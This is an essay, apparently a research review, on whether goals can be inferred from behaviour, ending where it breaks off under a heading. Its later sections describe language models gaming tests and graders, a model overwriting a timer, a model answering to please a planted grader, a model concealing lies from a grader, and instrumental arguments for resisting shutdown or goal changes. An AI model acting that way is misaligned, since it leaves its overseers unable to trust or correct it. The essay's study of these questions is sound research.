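Philosophers have recently applied these ideas to large language models. One view is that a model is a kind of library, which only passes on meanings that people have already put into words. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, but find it harder to explain how a model could introduce a new name for a new thing. One explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to that thing. An interpretationist can accept this without first settling whether the model is conscious, if attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model explains its behaviour well.

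Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lay behind them, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, the fact that a model's text seems to have a purpose does not show that it has one.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. This is sensible because a model's behaviour raises the same difficulty as Alice's. A model that gives a helpful answer may be aiming to help the user, to say what its trainers would approve of, or to continue the text in the most likely way. These aims would lead to different answers in some situations, so experiments can help separate them. When aims would always lead to the same answer, an interpreter has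 to rely on charity or on what is happening inside the model.

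## Definitions of goals that leave the reward unspecified

An interpreter who relies on charity assumes something about what an agent could sensibly want. A formula might avoid this if it applied to every agent in the same way and specified no reward in advance. Researchers have proposed such formulas for goals, intelligence and power, but these still tend to depend on some assumption about reward.

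### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test of usefulness into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. An agent scores highly on a utility function if we can predict its choices much better than chance by assuming it is optimising that function.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves either towards it or away from it. In the simpler version of the measure, we already have a utility function in mind, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfect maximiser would always go to the cheese, but real animals make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, they find the most random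 policy that achieves it. This keeps the hypothesis from assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. Here these policies all have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The score compares the best of these policies with a random guess:

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(action) − log(1/k)]

E is the average over the mouse's actual behavior, and k is the number of actions available. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

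Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, or 0.69, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
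| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. The average utilities a mouse could achieve include very low ones, and a negative β describes a mouse that reliably achieves them. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a high score means the mouse's results are unlikely to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always getting it. They also prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the score unchanged. So we can learn from the score that the cheese matters to what the mouse does, but not whether the mouse wants it.

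They mention that a simple repair is to make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure with this property. It compares a model's performance on a task with the best the model could do with the abilities it has. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may build a tower shorter than the tallest possible and still get the full score of 1. Random performance gets 0, and anything worse gets a negative score. But the researchers have to specify the task before they can calculate the score.

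The sign is a sensible addition, but it brings charity back by assuming that agents do better than chance at getting what they want.

### When every utility function is allowed

Often we don't know which utility function to try. The second version of the measure therefore scores every function in some class and keeps the highest score. If the class contains all functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter, because a utility function's zero point and unit make no difference. The mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it or be indifferent.

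This seems to define having a goal without specifying the reward. We can test the definition by enlarging the class. This grid has only four deterministic policies: going to the cheese, avoiding it, always turning left and always turning right.

| Mouse | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on direction turned | Utility depends on direction and the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|---|
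| Goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a utility function can reward whatever the mouse does in each situation, so every predictable mouse gets the top score. The measure then detects only predictability. McGregor and colleagues found the same limitation when they asked which behaviours could be the uniquely best way to pursue some goal.

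MacDermott and colleagues are aware of this problem and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. One remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions, but Armstrong and Mindermann's results make it doubtful that favouring simplicity will lead to the right one. The other remedy, which works better, is to leave the agent's own actions out of the utility function. Somebody then has to decide which variables to include. If they leave out the grapes, an animal that follows grapes around may look aimless. The choice of variables is therefore an assumption about reward, although a much weaker one than (10, 0), since it might be only that the animal's motive concerns food.

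Even a reasonable class of utility functions can lead an observer to the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. They extended the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge and computed the best policy each time. The agent's score for the true reward function fell as the goal got easier, since more policies would have done well by accident. Its score with an unknown utility function stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better. An observer who took the highest-scoring function as the agent's goal would conclude that it cared about only a few of the goal squares, when it was rewarded equally for all of them.

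A theorem in the same paper shows that terminal goals are even harder to identify. If the mouse's movements can affect whether it eats only through where it ends up, it must score at least as high for its location as for eating. So we can't tell from the score whether being beside the cheese is a terminal goal or only a means to eating it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise further difficulties. A mouse that searches a maze with no cheese in it scores 0 for cheese, just like one that wanders about, because nothing either mouse does affects whether it gets any. And if every trial offers the same cheese to a hungry mouse, its behaviour can't show whether it wants this piece, any piece or relief from hunger. MacDermott and colleagues can accept the first case, since they treat a score as evidence about goals and say that a lack of evidence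 doesn't imply a lack of goals. That is reasonable for a measure, but the score would fail as a definition of having a goal, because the mouse in the empty maze may still want cheese.

### Averaging over every reward

Instead of looking for one reward function that fits an agent, we could ask how well the agent would do with all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and found that most imply some goal without specifying it. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a formula:

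Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment, which includes a rule for handing out rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight.

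The formula doesn't specify a particular reward, but it assumes that the agent tries to get whatever reward the environment provides. Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, and compare the agent to an animal trained with treats. In a narrow sense the animal always wants treats, but in a broader sense its goal can be any trick the trainer chooses.

An animal with tastes of its own scores badly on this measure. Suppose one maze gives a reward of 1 for cheese and takes 10 bits to describe, and another gives a reward of 1 for grapes and takes 12 bits. An animal that goes to the cheese in both mazes scores 1/1,024 from the first and nothing from the second. An animal that always goes to the grapes scores 1/4,096. One that quickly learns which food is rewarded gets nearly the sum of the two. The first two animals may be equally clever and differ only in what they want,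 but the first scores four times as high as the second. Legg and Hutter's example of a narrow agent is the chess computer Deep Blue, which gets a very low score because it can do only one thing.

The size of the gap also depends on the programming language. Lengths of 10 and 12 bits in one language might be 12 and 10 in another, which would then favour the grape-seeker. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no similar bound holds for agents that act. For any computable routine, they build a weighting that makes the theoretically perfect agent, AIXI, stick to that routine. The weighting favours an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from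 it.

Suppose this environment gets ten times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities combined. Departing from the routine is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If following the routine is worth 0.5, AIXI will follow it. It will never find out that it is in an ordinary environment instead, because the two look the same until it departs from the routine. Leike and Hutter show that, with weightings of this kind, any computable policy can score close to the maximum and AIXI can score close to the minimum.

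Nobody has found a principle that makes one programming language the natural choice, so we can't appeal to a natural language to rule out such weightings as perverse. The choice of language matters most for the simplest environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments that take 100 bits or fewer to specify almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments take more.

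Another option is to drop the assumption that the agent wants the reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a broad class of utility functions and shows how to define the best policy for each. A universal agent can then have its own goals, but someone has to specify its utility function.

### Means that suit most ends

Averaging over possible rewards may be more useful for predicting an agent's means than its ends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He thinks we can still predict some of what an intelligent agent will do, because certain things help with most goals. An agent that survives can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival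 for its own sake. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. He allows for exceptions, since an agent might deliberately change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of this precise. They define an agent's power in a state as its average success over many possible reward functions:

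Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the return the agent would get from state s if it acted optimally for the reward function R. The average covers all reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose every place in a maze has a reward picked at random between 0 and 1. An animal locked in one place can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. If it can also move next door and settle there, it can take the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. The choice gives it more power, whichever place it would prefer.

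These figures depend on how we pick the rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that the locked room has the greatest possible power if we consider only a reward function that rewards being there. To avoid relying on one distribution, they take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values among the states. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is best for at least half of these rearrangements.

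Suppose an animal is in a maze where turning left leads only to bread, while turning right leads to a junction with cheese on one side and grapes on the other. The animal will end up with one food, the distances don't matter, and the rewards are 10, 6 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, the animal should turn left in the two that give bread the 10 and right in the other four. This majority grows as more options are added on the right. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise the bound for a small environment in the earlier paper from a half to three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

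The assumption about reward is now that whatever produces reward functions is about as likely to produce one rearrangement as another. We need this assumption to go from "most rearrangements" to "most animals". Natural selection doesn't work like this. If the animal's ancestors lived on bread, we should expect it to turn left, regardless of the other four orders.

Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which is that an agent need not pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that a wide range of agents would seek power however much it harmed others, a claim that some arguments about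 the dangers of AI depend on. A complete reward function already includes a person's scruples, as Turner and colleagues could correctly reply, but then the theorem applies to the bank robbery only after we have counted how many reward functions include such scruples.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He models agents that maximise expected utility and assigns their utility functions at random, assuming that no outcome is more likely than another to rank highly and that every utility function is possible. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless we know something about what it ultimately wants. The claim is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let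 it achieve almost any goal.

These results support the claim that agents with different ends will often have reasons to use the same means. We can't use them to identify a given agent's ends, because the more widely useful something is, the less we learn about an agent's ends by seeing the agent pursue it. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a cheese-lover or a grape-lover, and either kind would keep the door to the junction open 95% of the time. If we see the animal keep the door open, the probability that it loves cheese is still 50%.

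### What an optimal policy reveals about the world

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much we would learn about an unfamiliar environment by being told the best policy for it. If the environment has n states with m actions in each, and we start out knowing nothing about where each action leads, we would learn n log₂ m bits. This amount is the same for every reward function that depends on the state and isn't constant.

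The proof groups the possible environments by which policy is best in each. A policy assigns one action to each state, so with m actions and n states there are mⁿ policies. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy. Each policy is best in an equal share of the environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the total.

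For a maze with 10 states and four actions in each, this comes to 20 bits, or about one part in a million. That is still far from a full map, since describing such a maze takes 360 independent probabilities when the effects of actions are uncertain. The result also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, has no memory, never acts at random and behaves perfectly.

To learn about an agent's world from its policy, we need to know which reward the policy is best for. The amount of information is the same for every reward, but what we learn depends on the reward. For example, we can infer where the cheese is from an animal's turn to the left only if we already know that the animal wants cheese.

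Harwood and colleagues have to exclude constant rewards because they make every policy equally good, so we could learn nothing about the world from the agent's policy. The zero reward is one of these, and no observed behaviour could rule it out. Even a result this general therefore has to assume that the agent prefers some things to others.

### Control in place of reward

Other theories try to explain behaviour without a reward function at all. One candidate for its replacement is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. The usual formula is

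Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the information, in bits, that the agent's action A carries about the next state S′. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all choices of the action probabilities p(a). When actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. It is 1 bit at a junction where the agent must go left or right, and 0 at the end of a corridor with no way back. Noise reduces empowerment because an action with random effects gives the agent less control.

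Like Turner's measure of power, empowerment stays the same if we swap the cheese and the grapes. Turner and colleagues say that when the two measures disagree, theirs gives the more intuitive answer. In their measure, a choice is valuable because it helps with possible goals, whereas empowerment includes every difference the agent can make, whether or not anyone could care about it.

Empowerment measures an agent's control, and it becomes a reward function only if we say that agents act to maximise it. It then assigns a number to each state, and the agent seeks states with higher numbers. If the animal can wait at the junction but can't return from either arm, maximising its empowerment one step ahead would keep it at the junction, where it would eat nothing. If it looked further ahead, it might eat because starving would leave it with no control, but it would choose whichever food kept more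 options open. Empowerment alone therefore can't explain an animal that likes cheese for its own sake.

In Abel's version, empowerment is the agent's influence over its environment, and "plasticity" is the environment's influence over the agent. Abel proved that the two are in tension. Hadi observes that this framework contains no goals or rewards, so it gives an agent no reason to do one thing rather than another. This is fair, but Abel was measuring what agents can do, which doesn't require explaining what they want.

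### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, replaces reward with probability. An agent has a model of the world and also a set of prior preferences, a probability distribution P(o) over the observations it expects to make if all goes well. A creature that lives at 37°C, for example, gives a high probability to feeling that temperature. The agent chooses actions that make the following quantity as large as possible:

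E[log P(o)] + expected information gain

The first term is higher when the agent expects observations that its prior preferences make probable. The second is how much the agent expects to learn about hidden features of the world.

The first term is hard to distinguish from a reward. If an animal's preferences give cheese a probability of 0.9 and grapes 0.1, log P(o) is −0.11 for cheese and −2.30 for grapes. Another animal might have these probabilities reversed. We could also take any rewards R and choose P(o) in proportion to e^R, so the rewards (10, 0) would make cheese about 22,000 times as probable as grapes. The question of why the rewards are (10, 0) remains, restated as why the animal "expects" cheese.

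The second term can change which arm the animal should choose. The gap between −0.11 and −2.30 is log 9. Suppose the animal would learn nothing in the cheese arm, but would discover which of ten equally likely things is true by going to the grapes. It would gain log 10 in information, which is slightly more than log 9, so it should go to the grapes. With eight possibilities, it should choose the cheese. The units of reward, which made no difference in the original maze, now matter because they determine how much cheese it takes to outweigh a given amount of information.

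Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens in the maze, so no fixed reward for cheese and grapes can reproduce it. But if we include the agent's beliefs in the state, we can treat information gain as another reward, as with Gershman's expected prediction error. In Hadi's account of the talk, Shenhav argued that separate objectives such as utility, information and empowerment would need something to arbitrate between them. Active inference avoids the need for an arbiter by measuring preferences and information in the same units and adding them, but it still needs a source for the preferences.

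A well-known objection to the theory is that creatures that simply avoided surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Defenders reply that animals like us don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, and that hunger would soon make such a room surprising. This is a good answer, but it relies on the content of the creature's prior preferences. If those preferences describe the conditions in which its ancestors survived, then evolution and bodily needs explain them, just as they explained set points.

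### Agency relative to a frame

All of these proposals require someone to choose variables, a programming language or a set of preferences. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that some such choice is unavoidable. They use a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these features depends on a prior choice by the observer.

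We choose where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program, we might draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which we choose. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include. If our description of a wall falling over includes a wrecking ball, we usually wouldn't call the wall the source of its fall. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count. A policy that gives a fixed response to each situation adapts if we count differences in its actions between situations, but not if we count only changes to the policy itself, because it stays the same.

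Goals also depend on a decision of this kind, as the broken thermostat example showed. Abel and colleagues call the set of four decisions a reference frame. If they are right, "this animal wants cheese" is incomplete without a reference frame, just as "this train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour" is incomplete until we say relative to what.

The formulas above support part of this. A mouse that always turns left has no goal if we consider only cheese, but has the strongest possible goal if we consider directions. Abel and colleagues also say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which their argument supports less well. For the source of action, for instance, they claim only that two plausible choices give opposite results in some cases. There could still be many other cases in which every plausible choice gives the same result.

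The comparison with motion also suggests a milder conclusion, because speeds measured in different frames can be converted into one another. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour on that train is moving at 105 relative to the track. Both speeds are objective, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one into the other. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined frames mathematically, so there is no such rule for agency. If someone found one, goals could depend on the frame and still be as objective as speeds are.

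Another reply is to look at mechanisms. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour is then both the criterion for agency and the evidence for it. If we could find the part of a system that represents cheese and guides the system towards it, we would have a reason to prefer one frame. But the paper acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is often fuzzy, so anyone studying mechanisms also has to choose a boundary first.

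Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted data points and a better program might have succeeded. Their stronger argument is that a mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and nothing inside it would then represent cheese as such. Whether it is searching for cheese or for yellow things depends partly on what is yellow in its world. Schroeder would say it wants yellow things, but that answer relies on a theory of desire as well as on the mechanism.

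Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose separating true goals from spurious ones by changing the environment and seeing which goals still predict what the agent does. If someone paints the cheese blue and the mouse ignores it, "wants yellow things" predicts that behavior better than "wants cheese" does. We still have to choose a frame, since we have to decide which changes to try and which predictions to care about. But people who start with different frames can use this method to discover that one of them predicts less well.

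Some facts about motives may also hold in every frame that can express them. A frame that leaves out which food an animal eats can't distinguish the animal with rewards of (10, 0) from the one with rewards of (0, 10). Frames that include the food may differ on whether the first animal wants cheese, salt or a reduction in drive, but they can all express the fact that the two animals respond differently when someone swaps the foods.

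## Whether trained AI systems want what they were rewarded for

Engineers write the reward function used to train an AI system, so they can look it up instead of inferring it from the system's behaviour. It is less clear whether knowing this function is enough to work out what the system wants. Language models are well suited to testing this because researchers can copy a model, change what the copies believe and compare what they do.

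### Where a language model's rewards come from

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and something scores them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two ways to produce the score. If an answer can be checked, a program can test whether the final number is right or whether the code runs correctly. For open-ended tasks such as giving advice, developers train a second model on human preferences, and this reward model estimates how good the answer is. The program costs little to run and gives the same answer the same score every time. The reward model is only an approximation, so the model in training can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

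A third way is to write the criteria down. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a constitution, which is a set of principles for all questions, from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts such criteria into essential points, important points, optional extras and pitfalls. A grader, often another language model, scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward can be a weighted sum:

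r(x, y) = Σ wₖ s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to explaining the dose and 1 to being brief. A short answer that names the right drug but omits the dose earns 6 out of 9.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of Chinese models whose rewards come from programs and test cases where possible. For other tasks, a grader that follows rubrics replaces the usual reward model. The network being trained is also the grader, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers.

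These rewards come from what developers want, which is a fairly good answer to the question of where the reward function comes from, though a model that grades itself also has some influence over how the criteria are applied. Shan and Shao note that training typically subtracts a penalty when the model's answers drift too far from those of an earlier version. The model's behaviour therefore still depends partly on what it learned from human text, and not only on the reward.

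### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who also worked on the theorems about power, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be about reward. He was disagreeing with many researchers who used to expect that a sufficiently capable system trained on reward would aim at reward itself.

The argument applies most directly to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's policy without building a model of the world. In the simplest version, an agent takes action a in state s and goes on to collect a return of G. The training program then changes the network's weights, θ, as follows:

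θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The learning rate α and the return G determine how far to move in that direction. The training program uses the return to compute the update, but the network need not receive the return as an input or represent it.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's neural network already contains some computation like "if that looks like rubbish, grab it", and each press strengthens that computation. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it. If it wants a tidy room, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press more and tidy less.

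Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. A person could become one by often thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry" before eating, because the reward would strengthen that thought. Most people think about the pizza and their friends instead.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that mainly want fitness. Selection for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a desire for red objects just as much as a desire for reward.

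Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward if it explores every possibility. By that standard, a person would have to cross the world to take a drug just because it would be extremely rewarding. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

These arguments show that we can't infer a motive from the mathematics of training, but a trained agent could still care about reward. Turner thought that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected capable agents to do so at least weakly.

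### The coin at the end of the level

In an early demonstration in 2022, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the experiment.

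Both motives earn full reward during training, so the reward doesn't favour either one. Telling them apart requires changing the game the agent plays. A third possibility is that the agent wants reward itself, which would require it to have some idea of what earns reward.

| Motive | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin moved to the left | Coin moved to the left, and the agent knows that only the right-hand end now earns reward |
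|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes right | Goes left | Goes left |
| Go right | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Get reward | Goes right | Goes left | Goes right |

Moving the coin distinguishes the first motive from the second but not from the third. We have to change what the agent believes about the reward to tell the first and third apart. The agent in the experiment probably had no such beliefs, but language models' training data includes a lot of text about how developers train them.

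### Models that game their tests

By 2025, language models often found ways to score well without doing what their developers intended. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists examples such as writing a test's expected answers directly into the code, training on test data, and playing down problems. Some readers took this behavior as evidence that Turner was wrong.

In December 2025, Turner replied that people were using "reward hacking" for two different things. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended solution to a badly specified task. A model that wants reward for its own sake would try to increase its reward score directly, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8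 of 33,000 trials.

The distinction is sound, but the evidence supports only a narrower claim, because a model could choose all its actions for the sake of reward and still leave the reward function alone, as Turner acknowledges. The distinction can also be hard to apply. For example, one model that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. The timer could count as part of the reward function or as one of its inputs, like a camera.

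Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments, which was that agents would develop other motives before they knew anything about reward. This seems true of children, but a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. The model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward, and may apply it to itself.

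Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser on its own. To refute this, someone would have to find a model that chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The second condition makes the prediction harder to refute than the 2022 claim, because the original definition of a reward optimiser did not require trying to influence the signal.

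Other researchers attribute the same behaviour to a weaker motive. On this view, o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, wanted to "solve the task" in some coding contexts, where solving the task could include interfering with the tests. This motive is closer to the reward than to what users want, but a model with it might not care about the reward number. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking.

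### Agents that track or plan for reward

Critics of the 2022 argument also point out that a training method that doesn't use a model of the world can still produce a network that does. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. A simple network that receives no information will learn to pull the left lever if that one is rewarded during training. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one. But if the same method is used to train a network that has a memory and sees its past rewards, and the reward switches levers often during training, that network can learn to change levers after a few failures without any further change to its weights.

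A good statistician would do the same. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and there is a 1% chance that the levers have just been swapped. A failure is four times as likely if they have been swapped, so each failure in a row multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should switch levers after the fourth.

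The example shows that a policy-gradient method can produce a network whose behaviour tracks reward closely, so we can't simply infer what a trained network does from how its training method works. It doesn't show that the network would choose reward over its task, because its only task is to pull the lever that gives reward.

Agents that plan using a reward model pose a more direct challenge. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, was rewarded for winning and searches ahead for moves that are likely to win. These systems aim at predicted reward because their designers built them to, and Turner's argument doesn't cover them. In best-of-n sampling, though, only the system as a whole aims at predicted reward. The language model inside it would write the same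 answers if someone removed the reward model.

People plan too, and they don't always seem to aim at reward. Some sacrifice themselves for others, and many say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. One reply is that people do aim at reward but predict it badly, because they imagine only a few vivid outcomes, such as their family's grief. If so, a more capable planner should come closer to maximising reward.

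Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, gives a reason to doubt that a planner of this kind aims at reward. It usually judges a plan by its learned value function, because the reward function can only respond once the plan is under way. Many people avoid an addictive drug that would be very rewarding, because their value function already counts addiction as bad. Better planning would make them better at avoiding it. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes their rewards to fit their values. Whether a planning agent aims at reward therefore depends on what its value function has learned to favour, and we can't settle that just by observing that it plans.

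### Designing a reward and designing a motive

Byrnes distinguishes designing a reward function from designing a motivation. A reward function is code that fills a certain place in a learning algorithm. People usually describe the motivation they want in ordinary language, such as "care about what users need", and nobody knows how to translate this into code that could recognise users and their needs inside a network. Byrnes points out that someone who could do this might not need reinforcement learning, because they could put the motivation directly into the part of the system that chooses plans.

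On this account, how a trained agent relates to its reward function is a question for computer science, and the answer depends on the algorithm. A learner with unlimited time in a small, fully explored world will usually end up maximising its reward. In other conditions, it might care about the reward function, ignore it or never find out that it exists. De Font-Reaulx also separates the reward signal from the agent's aim, by proposing that reward signals are evidence of value.

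The distinction matters most when a grader can see only part of what a model does. A penalty for lying is then the same as a penalty for getting caught, so a model that dislikes lying and one that dislikes getting caught can earn identical rewards throughout training. Byrnes expects training to produce the second motive if the grader misses enough lies, since an honest model would pass up some reward. Even if the developers wanted honesty and wrote a rubric that required it, we can't infer from this which motive the model has.

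### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, presents a way to test for reward-seeking. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. An agent can score well without being reward-seeking in this sense. For example, one that drove a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game did not qualify, because it had no idea that anything was grading it.

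A model's written reasoning sometimes seems to show plainly that it wants to satisfy its grader. A version of o3 had to give a user a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But written reasoning is unreliable evidence of motives, because models can act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and their reasoning often doesn't match what they do. Changing the instructions doesn't solve the problem either. Some models recognised the conflict between user and grader as a test, and sided with the user because they thought the real graders would reward that.

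The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents that treated some invented fact as true, and trained a model to predict the text. For example, the documents might describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The documents never showed an AI system acting on this information, because the model might then have copied the behavior.

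Teaching a single belief turned out to be ambiguous. A model that believes its grader likes list comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. So the team trained two copies of each model. The first copy learned that the grader G prefers some feature f while another party D prefers the opposite, and the second copy learned the reverse. The measure compares how often the two copies use the feature:

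Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is how often f occurs in the copy that believes the grader wants f, and the second is how often it occurs in the copy that believes D wants f. Suppose D is the user, f is writing list comprehensions, and the two copies write them 80% and 50% of the time. The gap is then +30 points. A model that writes them 80% of the time out of habit has a gap of 0, because the habit affects both copies equally. A model that follows the user has a negative gap.

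The researchers averaged over different features using log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), in place of each rate R. A rise from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. Without this step, a feature that was already very rare or very common could hardly affect the average.

### How the gap changed during training

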